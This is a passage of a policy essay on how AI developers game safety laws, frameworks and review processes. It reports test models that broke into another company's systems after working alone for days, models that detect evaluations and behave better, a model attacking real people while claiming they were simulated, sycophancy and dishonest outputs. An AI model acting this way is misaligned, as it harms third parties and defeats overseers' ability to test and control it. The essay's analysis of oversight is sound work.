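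Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House but not to override a presidential veto in either chamber. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

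### Objections to a government limit

A limit may be wrong from the start or soon go out of date, and a developer that passed an outdated test would have the government's approval. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world results.

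Congress can avoid fixing the details in statute by leaving them to an agency, as the SAFE AI Act would, but the agency then needs staff who can keep the standards current. Lorica expects government to struggle to hire enough of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal rules, warns that a government gate binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It also notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from nothing. On that view, CAISI would need more capacity to do the job, but the job is small enough for Congress to fund.

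Developers can game a government test as well. They can train a model on tasks like those in the test, or add safeguards that block the test's questions but not similar ones. Some models can also detect that they are being tested. Evaluators inside the company could change the tasks without notice and ask which version of the model they were given. Secret tests are harder to game, but they make it harder for a developer to challenge a bad result.

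The objection from rarity is more basic, because the outcome that matters most is one that officials cannot wait to measure. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and a developer actually runs a risk of 1 in 100, ten times too high. The chance that it gets through ten years without a catastrophe is still:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that a developer was within the limit. To show this with 95% confidence from its record alone, the developer would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Officials have to measure something else, such as a model's hacking ability, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how often smaller incidents occur. Each measure is useful only if there is a good argument linking it to the risk of catastrophe.

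### What a test result means

A rule might forbid a model, with its safeguards on, from helping expert testers break into a realistic company network. If the testers make 20 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even if the rate is 1%, an attacker who tries 500 times has a 99% chance of getting in at least once.

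Whether the model has passed therefore depends on how many attempts a real attacker could make, whether the developer would notice them, and how the testers' skills and tools compare with the attacker's. Collman and colleagues criticise companies for treating test results as an upper limit on what a model can do. A government that treated 20 failed attacks as proof of safety would make the same mistake, so someone has to examine the reasoning that leads from the score to the decision.

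The same is true when a model does alarmingly well. The AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards off. An official who had only those results would also have needed evidence about the safeguards, and would have had to judge whether it was convincing, before deciding whether to block a release. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would make that judgement instead of the company. The Secretary would not profit from the launch, but would probably rely on the developer for much of the evidence.

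Congress could remove most of this discretion at the time of release by barring from the market any model that scored above a set level of hacking ability. But officials would have to justify that level when they set it, and the rule would not account for how good a model's safeguards were.

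## How document requirements are gamed

A government limit would still depend largely on evidence from developers, and most duties already in force concern documents that developers write about themselves. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that compares AI companies' conduct with their published policies, revealed many of the known problems with these documents. The companies dispute several of its allegations. Outsiders rarely know enough about a company's motives to tell gaming from carelessness or honest error.

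### Publishing late or not at all

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and follow them. xAI's first draft, from February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version came out in August, six months after the company's own deadline, according to Gallagher's article on the Midas Project's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without the promised model card. The company risked little beyond criticism, because California's SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026. Six other companies that made the Seoul promise, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI, had published no framework when Stelling and colleagues carried out their study.

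Chinese developers publish even less. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to them, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though the companies may have tested them privately. The count starts before safety reports were common anywhere, so the rate for recent models could be higher. Some of the companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not sign the Seoul commitments and never promised to publish a framework, so they were not gaming those commitments by publishing nothing.

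A company can also publish a great deal and still omit information it promised. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign a tier from one to three for each. But *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September gave no tiers. The cards reported results under the company's older Preparedness Framework, which has no assessment for loss of control. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

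OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. If so, the newer document may not require a separate set of results. Even then, the Preparedness Framework cannot supply the loss-of-control assessment. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

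### Committing to little

A developer with a vague framework makes fewer commitments it can break. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, measured how much twelve companies had committed to. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published the reasoning behind all 780 scores.

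Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI just behind at 33%. The median was 18%. The benchmark was deliberately ambitious, so low scores from a young industry were unsurprising. However, the researchers calculated that a company that adopted every peer's best practice would score 51%, almost three times the median.

That figure combines the highest score any company achieved on each criterion, using the same weights. Suppose there were only two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 80% and 10% while another scored 20% and 60%. Their averages would be 45% and 40%, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 70%.

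| Area | Median | Best single company | Every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

Governance has the largest gap between the median score and what companies could achieve by copying one another. Risk committees and internal audits are well established in other industries, so many developers could adopt them if they chose. In risk analysis, even the industry's best practices combined score only 28%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods may not exist yet. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and eight of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified. None of the twelve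 promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

Discretionary wording lowered many scores. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". A company that says it "may consider" a pause can almost never break that promise, though Stelling and colleagues accept that this flexibility may be practical when nobody knows which safeguards will work.

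The study scored only whether a commitment was present, not its quality or whether the company kept it, so a careless company with an impressive framework would outscore a careful one that publishes little. Some scores also depended on judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The 51% figure may include promises that were easy to make. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five with the most capable models, and Stelling and colleagues note that such companies may face less pressure to act on what they write.

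A company can also make detailed promises in one document and submit a different one to satisfy the law. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards tied to them. SB 53 allows this because it sets no minimum level of protection. Anyone could compare the two documents, but the differences did not show a violation, because the more detailed promises were in the voluntary policy.

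### Rewriting a promise

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. By comparing the versions, the researchers found several commitments that had become weaker or less precise.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Have outside testers try to defeat its safeguards | It "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications |
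| xAI, February to August 2025 | Notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases | It "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 2 to version 3 | Update a safety case through further attacks on the model and new threat models | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, version 2 to version 3 | A threshold for speeding up AI research, such as doubling the pace of 2020–2024 | Substantially speeding up research from "historical rates" |

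xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft. Grok 4, which it had released a month before the final version, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. A company may find that a threshold was badly chosen, or simplify its public text while keeping stricter rules internally. Neither company gave a clear justification for the changes, so outsiders could not tell. The study lowered their scores, which was the only consequence it recorded. SB 53 now requires large developers to justify material changes.

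In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and explained why. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Loosening the promise eases that pressure but removes much of the promise's value. Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree about which effect matters more, and the answer depends partly on whether anyone outside the company can check the test.

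### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but it was "activating the associated safeguards".

The Midas Project said some of those safeguards were missing. It argued that a High rating required protection against the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put this protection in place before release. Because SB 53 makes a developer's framework binding, the Midas Project alleged a violation of state law.

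OpenAI denied the watchdog's claim that it had violated California's new AI safety law (Nolan, 2026). The company called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

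This reading has some logic, because a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to act against its developer. But OpenAI set it out in the safety report released with the model, too late for anyone to challenge it before launch. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the original text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was using other tests as proxies. It had therefore written the condition, interpreted it and chosen the tests for whether the model met it.

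In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, after reportedly working on their own for days. By then, even OpenAI's narrower reading seemed to require the safeguards, and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where they were. Nolan's later article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean …* (2026), describes a second dispute over wording. Several experts thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed, based on a plain reading of the definition, but noted that it refers to flaws "of all severity levels", which left room for argument. When Nolan asked about the rating, OpenAI did not answer directly.

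California appears to have announced no finding on GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, a representative of the attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In response to the July break-in, the state opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It announced a lawsuit in mid-November (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

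The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Unfair competition law can also cover conduct that other statutes forbid. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during its tests, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. No court has yet decided whether this is true, but if it is, the published assurances were a poor guide to what was happening inside the company.

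SB 53 made the meaning of one passage in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute a legal question with a possible penalty. Without the law, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a voluntary promise. But the attorney general would still have to establish what OpenAI's own words required. A company with looser wording would be safer still, so the law gives developers a reason to be vague.

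Dean Ball, as summarised by Gallagher, sees SB 53's lack of prescription as arguably a strength because the field changes so fast. Legislators could respect that argument and still discourage vagueness. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a framework law could apply the same rule to developers' frameworks. It could also require developers to publish any interpretation that weakens a safeguard, then wait some weeks before relying on it. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

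### Choosing favourable tests

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 models. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A Google spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that further tests had confirmed it was safe to launch.

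A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Based on the scores and the timing, Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which would mean the public had used it for seven days before its card appeared. Even if Google's account is right, a reasoning mode that more than doubles a model's score on one test could also make it better at dangerous tasks. The framework left Google to decide whether the improvement was "meaningful" enough for new evaluations.

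xAI set itself a clearer rule in August 2025. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The published score made the conflict obvious, and xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control may be greater with such models, because people use them as agents that act on their own. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%.

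A score just under the limit could reflect better training, training aimed at that particular test, or luck. Suppose an honesty test has 1,000 questions and a model's true rate of lying is 52%. By chance, it will score below 50% about one time in ten. If a developer tests five versions with the same true rate and releases the one with the lowest score, the chance that at least one of them passes is:

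1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Nothing suggests that xAI did this. But a developer that did could report the winning score accurately, and readers would not know about the four other versions unless the report had to mention them.

### When the result does not support the conclusion

A company may also run a reasonable test and conclude too much from it. OpenAI's use of proxy tests for GPT-5.3-Codex is an example. A model can do poorly on a proxy test and still have the ability the test is meant to measure. The results could therefore support the statement that OpenAI had not observed long-range autonomy. They gave weaker support to the decision that the safeguards were unnecessary, because that decision required some confidence that the model lacked the ability.

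The gap is harder to see when a model recognises that it is being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for instance by giving it a chance to deceive someone. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The developer can then report exactly what it saw and still mislead readers about what the model will do after release.

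A simple calculation gives the worst case. Let *r* be the share of tests in which the model suspects a test, and *b* the rate at which it misbehaves when it suspects nothing. If suspicion always makes it behave well, the developer will observe misbehaviour at a rate of:

(1 − *r*) × *b*

With *r* at 96% and *b* at 10%, the developer would observe misbehaviour in 0.4% of tests. If the model never suspected a test in real use, the report would understate the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of 25.

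The real effect is probably smaller, because a model can wonder whether it is being tested and then act as it would have anyway. In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, a reviewer used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge then scored how strongly any awareness of being tested had influenced the model. Such awareness appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Setting *r* to 43% in the worst-case calculation gives an observed rate of 5.7%, a much smaller distortion.

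But 43% is only the share of transcripts in which awareness mattered. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the system card gives little information on whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic disclosed the problem, but readers still cannot tell how much to adjust its other results. Anthropic could help by reporting how often the model misbehaved with and without signs of awareness, ideally on the same tasks.

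A developer can also use a model's awareness of being tested as an excuse to dismiss a bad result. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an AI Security Institute evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. A report that leaves out such cases because the model "knew it was a test" could omit some of its most useful findings.

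### Documents written by AI

There is little public evidence about how much of their safety documentation developers now leave to AI models, but a model could help them game an assessment. Stelling and colleagues published suggested improvements for every company on every criterion. A company could give a model these suggestions and its rivals' frameworks, and ask for a new framework that would score well. If the new framework copied every peer's best wording, the company's score could rise to about 51% without any change in how its staff work.

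A long, specific document used to be modest evidence of effort because someone had to spend time writing it. It is weaker evidence when a model can produce one in minutes. More importantly, one reason to require a risk assessment is that writing it makes managers think about the hazard. A company can meet the requirement without much of that thinking if a model drafts the assessment and a manager approves it after a quick read.

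Using AI this way isn't always gaming. A careful team could have a model check its report for missing details or contradictions, which might well improve it. A rule against AI drafting would be hard to enforce and would also prevent these uses. It would make more sense to ask the person who signs the report to explain, without help, which result worried them most and what they did about it.

### What would show that documents track safety

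Only a dozen or so frameworks have been published and there have been few serious incidents, so we cannot yet learn much by checking whether companies with better documents have fewer accidents. OpenAI had the second-highest score in the SaferAI study and was later responsible for the July break-in. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on the scores, but it is a single case, and companies with the most capable models also have more ways to cause a serious accident.

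Predictions would provide evidence faster. A developer could state in each report how likely it is that outsiders will find a way around a particular safeguard within 90 days. If it made 50 predictions at 10% each, about five should come true. If 15 did, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and readers would know the developer's reports understate risk. The predictions would have to concern safeguards that people are really trying to defeat, or the developer could fill its record with easy ones.

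Another check is whether safety reports ever lead a company to delay a launch or change its terms, as some should if the reports matter. OpenAI has cancelled at least one release over safety concerns, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). A single cancellation could be exceptional, so it would help to know how many launches each company considered, how many it changed after a bad result, and whether staff wrote each assessment before or after the launch decision.

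The most direct evidence of gaming is in companies' internal records. In August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the July break-in, including internal reviews and any complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing. Investigators could compare records like these with what the company published at the time. If staff repeatedly warned of dangers that the public reports left out, those reports were not a reliable guide to safety, even if they looked complete.

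## How process requirements are gamed

Under a process standard, inspectors would read a company's internal records first, so the company has a reason to manage what they contain. A developer games a process requirement when its staff carry out every required step, including committee meetings and officer sign-offs, but something else, such as a launch date, settles the decision. To show gaming, an inspector has to find signs that the company would have made the same decision without those steps.

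### Committees that cannot stop a release

If a developer's framework says that a safety committee will weigh all the evidence on cyber risk before each release, the company can keep that promise and still ignore the committee's conclusions. Employers did something similar after the American civil rights laws of the 1960s. Many organisations set up equal opportunity offices but gave them no real authority to change discriminatory behaviour, according to research summarised in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015).

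A company games a review requirement when it presents an advisory committee's review as a safeguard but never lets an objection affect a launch. A committee isn't a sham just because its role is advisory. OpenAI's leadership, for example, may reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI discloses this in its framework.

A weak committee usually leaves a long run of approvals, but so can a strong one, because staff who respect a committee fix problems before they face it. If a committee has approved 30 releases out of 30, its true refusal rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. An inspector would learn more by comparing drafts from before and after the committee's review, because an influential committee's questions will have led to an extra test or a tighter safeguard in some proposals, while a committee without influence will tend to leave them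 unchanged. It also matters whether the committee can order another week of testing itself or has to ask the executive who wants to launch.

### Reasons written after the decision

Staff can also decide first and write the justification later. This is sometimes innocent, since people often settle a matter in conversation and write it up the next day. But people who have already made a decision tend to select evidence that supports it, and their memo may look just like one used to make the decision.

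The clearest public case is from 2022. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to review major deployments. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first disputed the account, then confirmed that it had run the trial without the board's prior review and said the board approved the tests later.

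In that case the dates revealed the problem. They often will, because documents have version histories and computer systems log when a model first becomes available to users. An inspector can compare these records with the date on the approval. An inspector can also check the content, since a memo written after the decision may cite test results that did not exist when the company decided, or keep the same conclusion through several drafts while the evidence for it changes.

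### Minutes that record little

A company that expects investigators to read its minutes may write as little as possible in them. An entry such as "The committee discussed cyber risk and approved the release" can be accurate without showing whether anyone objected.

Involving lawyers can further limit the records available to outsiders. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, but an employee who sends a worrying analysis to a company lawyer and asks for advice may make that message hard for outsiders to obtain. In its antitrust case over Google's search business, the Justice Department accused the company of training employees to copy lawyers into sensitive business messages and ask for advice, and said that the lawyers often never replied. Google called the suggestion that it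 had hidden evidence "flatly wrong". The judge declined to impose sanctions in 2024, though he criticised how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. The case did not concern AI safety, but Google's parent company also owns Google DeepMind.

A company that withholds documents as privileged in an American lawsuit normally has to list them, with dates, senders and recipients. If the list shows that lawyers joined a technical discussion the day after a bad test result, an investigator can ask what legal question came up that day. Legal advice about a risky release can be proper, so a regulator shouldn't treat a lawyer's presence as proof of concealment. A rule could instead require the company to keep a separate factual record of the test results, the options and the objections, which lawyers may read but may not add their advice to.

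### Objections that go nowhere

A developer can keep likely objectors out of a review meeting by not inviting them or by moving them to another project beforehand. An inspector can check for this by comparing the list of people who ran the tests with the list of people who attended the review. If the engineer who found the worst result was absent, the developer should be able to explain why. Former employees and confidential complaints may provide information that the minutes omit.

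A company can also hear an objection and then give it no weight. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI later disclosed that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. It launched anyway because its formal evaluations and trials with users looked good. OpenAI said this was the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block future launches, even when they rest on testers' impressions and the test results are good.

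This was probably not gaming, since OpenAI had asked for the testers' opinions, weighed them and published the embarrassing part. However, its review had no rule for what to do when experts were uneasy and the measurements were favourable, so OpenAI went with the measurements. A company that wanted to ignore its testers could use the same gap every time. To tell whether a company was doing this, an inspector would need to know how often testers raised such warnings and what happened to those launches.

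### When the launch date decides

A developer can complete every step of a safety procedure and still make it less effective by rushing to meet a deadline. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date that its leaders had set, and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

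In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups testing OpenAI's newest models had recently had only days for work that once took months. Some o3 testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 testers. The newspaper also reported that some safety tests used earlier versions of a model instead of the one released to the public. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient, that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks, and that the earlier versions were "basically identical" to the released ones.

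A shorter test can be as good as a longer one, since a team with good software might do in three days what took its predecessors three weeks. OpenAI could therefore easily support its reply by listing what testers did for each model, including the hours of expert work and the tests they dropped for lack of time. Without that list, outsiders can only compare dates. Whether a company sets the launch date before it sees the results matters more than how many days testing takes. If it does, and the date doesn't move when a test overruns, the date probably determines how much evidence the committee gets.

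A developer can also avoid a procedure by concluding that it does not apply. OpenAI concluded this about the disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and xAI did so about its honesty threshold for a coding model. Each company decided the scope of its own rule, so an inspector should ask who decided that a rule did not cover a model and whether that person had already seen the results.

### Why reviewers accept empty procedures

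Inspectors would still have to act on these signs if they found them, and research on auditing suggests that many do not look far enough to find them. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits had spread through British public life faster than evidence that they worked. An auditor who cannot judge the quality of teaching or medical care directly can still check whether the organisation has a system for monitoring quality. The audit then examines the organisation's own checks rather than the work itself. Power called such audits rituals of verification, because they can reassure people whether or not anything has improved.

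Power described two ways auditing goes wrong. In what he called decoupling, an organisation sets up a unit to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In colonisation, the audit's demands take over the work, and people spend their time on whatever is easy to verify. A safety team at an AI company could write committee papers that product managers ignore, or drop an exploratory test because the results would be hard to fit into the required form. Power was interpreting how institutions behave and did not measure whether audits reduce harm, so inspectors can learn from his account what to watch for, but not how common it is.

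American law gives companies a direct reason to appear compliant, because it often treats a firm more leniently if it has an "effective" compliance programme. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, a 2003 law review article, Krawiec argues that the outward signs of an effective programme are easy to copy, while courts and regulators struggle to judge whether it works, especially after the fact. A firm that profits from misconduct can therefore adopt a code of conduct, training and a compliance office to reduce its liability without reducing the misconduct. Managers may do this because breaking the law is profitable for the company, or because they gain personally while shareholders bear most of the losses.

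Honest firms suffer as well. Krawiec points out that violations are bound to happen in any large organisation, so even a well-run one has to adopt the same structures as its rivals to avoid harsh treatment when one occurs. If every AI developer has a safety committee because a court might ask about it, having one no longer distinguishes the careful developers. Krawiec objects that the law rewards these structures without good evidence that they work. She does not claim that all compliance programmes are fake, and she accepts that most managers probably want to prevent violations.

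The best evidence of how courts respond comes from employment discrimination cases. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of grievance procedures, formal evaluations or anti-harassment policies that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to draw this inference when the employee had little clout and when the law required them to rule on something they could not observe.

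The quality of a committee's reasoning about an AI model, like a manager's motive for dismissing someone, is hard to observe, so a judge who has to assess it may be tempted to count the committee's meetings instead. California's SB 53 could raise this problem because it excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A well-documented safety committee would look like evidence of reasonableness and good faith, even if its members never saw the most important result.

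Krieger and colleagues found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on a procedure without examining whether it was adequate. The pattern was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees more, so it is harder to explain as sympathy for business. They suggest that judges under time pressure use a familiar procedure as a shortcut for assessing fairness. The result is a correlation, and some of those employers may have deserved to win, but the judges had not asked the questions needed to tell which ones did.

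More hopefully, Krieger and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, which found that diversity training and evaluations did little for women and minorities, but that structures holding the organisation accountable for concrete goals increased their numbers in management. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of a later book by Edelman, suggests future research on when symbolic structures might be effective. Studies of pollution and accounting partly answer that question.

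### Planning laws that reduced pollution

In the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* gives Massachusetts as an example. Its law required managers to plan how to use fewer toxic substances, but it set no emissions limit and prescribed no equipment. A factory could presumably have filed a plan and changed nothing.

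Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested whether that happened by following just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and comparing those in states with planning laws to those elsewhere. Plants under the laws reduced the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants, and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source. According to Coglianese and Nash, they cut releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants.

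This is good evidence that a process requirement can change behaviour. The plants did not choose to be covered, so the result probably does not just reflect cleaner firms signing up. However, the states that passed such laws may have differed from the others in ways that also affected pollution. Total weight is an imperfect measure because a pound of one chemical can be far more harmful than a pound of another. A separate study of state programmes and a 1990 federal law, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, also found strong evidence that pollution-prevention policies can affect toxic releases.

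Coglianese and Nash think planning helps partly because managers find savings they had never looked for. They also warn that without adequate incentives or a change of attitude, firms may treat planning as a formality. Many participants at the conference they were summarising doubted that planning alone would lead a firm to make a large investment or change its strategy. Postponing a major launch is that kind of decision for an AI developer, so planning may do more to improve its routine tests than to make it give up a profitable release.

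### A voluntary code that did not

After the Bhopal disaster and several years of falling public trust, the American chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that the codes set standards for what firms did but didn't specify how far emissions should fall. A firm could satisfy the call for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. No outsider had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

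King and Lenox studied data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some tests they improved more slowly.

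The finding that members improved more slowly is the less certain one. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, and they advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but King and Lenox found no evidence that membership had helped.

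They attribute the result to opportunism. A shared code can be a "smoke screen" because it makes firms look alike, which gives bad performers some of the good performers' reputation. If an accident happens, a firm can point to its membership as proof that it cared. AI companies that publish similar frameworks and set up similar committees could get the same protection if outsiders cannot tell which committees have influence.

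King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up to police its own plants. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the institute. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and regulation reduced the competition between them.

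The chemical industry's trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, later changed course and made outside verification a condition of membership, according to Coglianese and Nash. King has since listed what effective programmes have in common in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*: pressure from activists or the threat of regulation, clear and impartial checks on compliance, and a forum in which members can revise the rules.

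### Watching firms and punishing them

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep that promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record were significantly less likely to keep it.

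One way to reconcile this with King and Lenox's conclusion about sanctions is to distinguish between making a promise and keeping it. A firm that promises under threat may only want the threat to go away, but regular inspection afterwards makes an empty promise harder to maintain. Short and Toffel still conclude that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* reports Short's view that activists can add "another set of eyeballs". Groups such as the Midas Project already do this for AI companies, though mostly from outside the companies.

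If the study's finding about poor performers also holds for AI developers, regulators should be most skeptical of new promises from the companies with the worst records, and should inspect those companies most closely. After a failure, a company often announces a new committee or a stricter review, and regulators are tempted to accept it as a remedy.

### Weak controls that companies did not report

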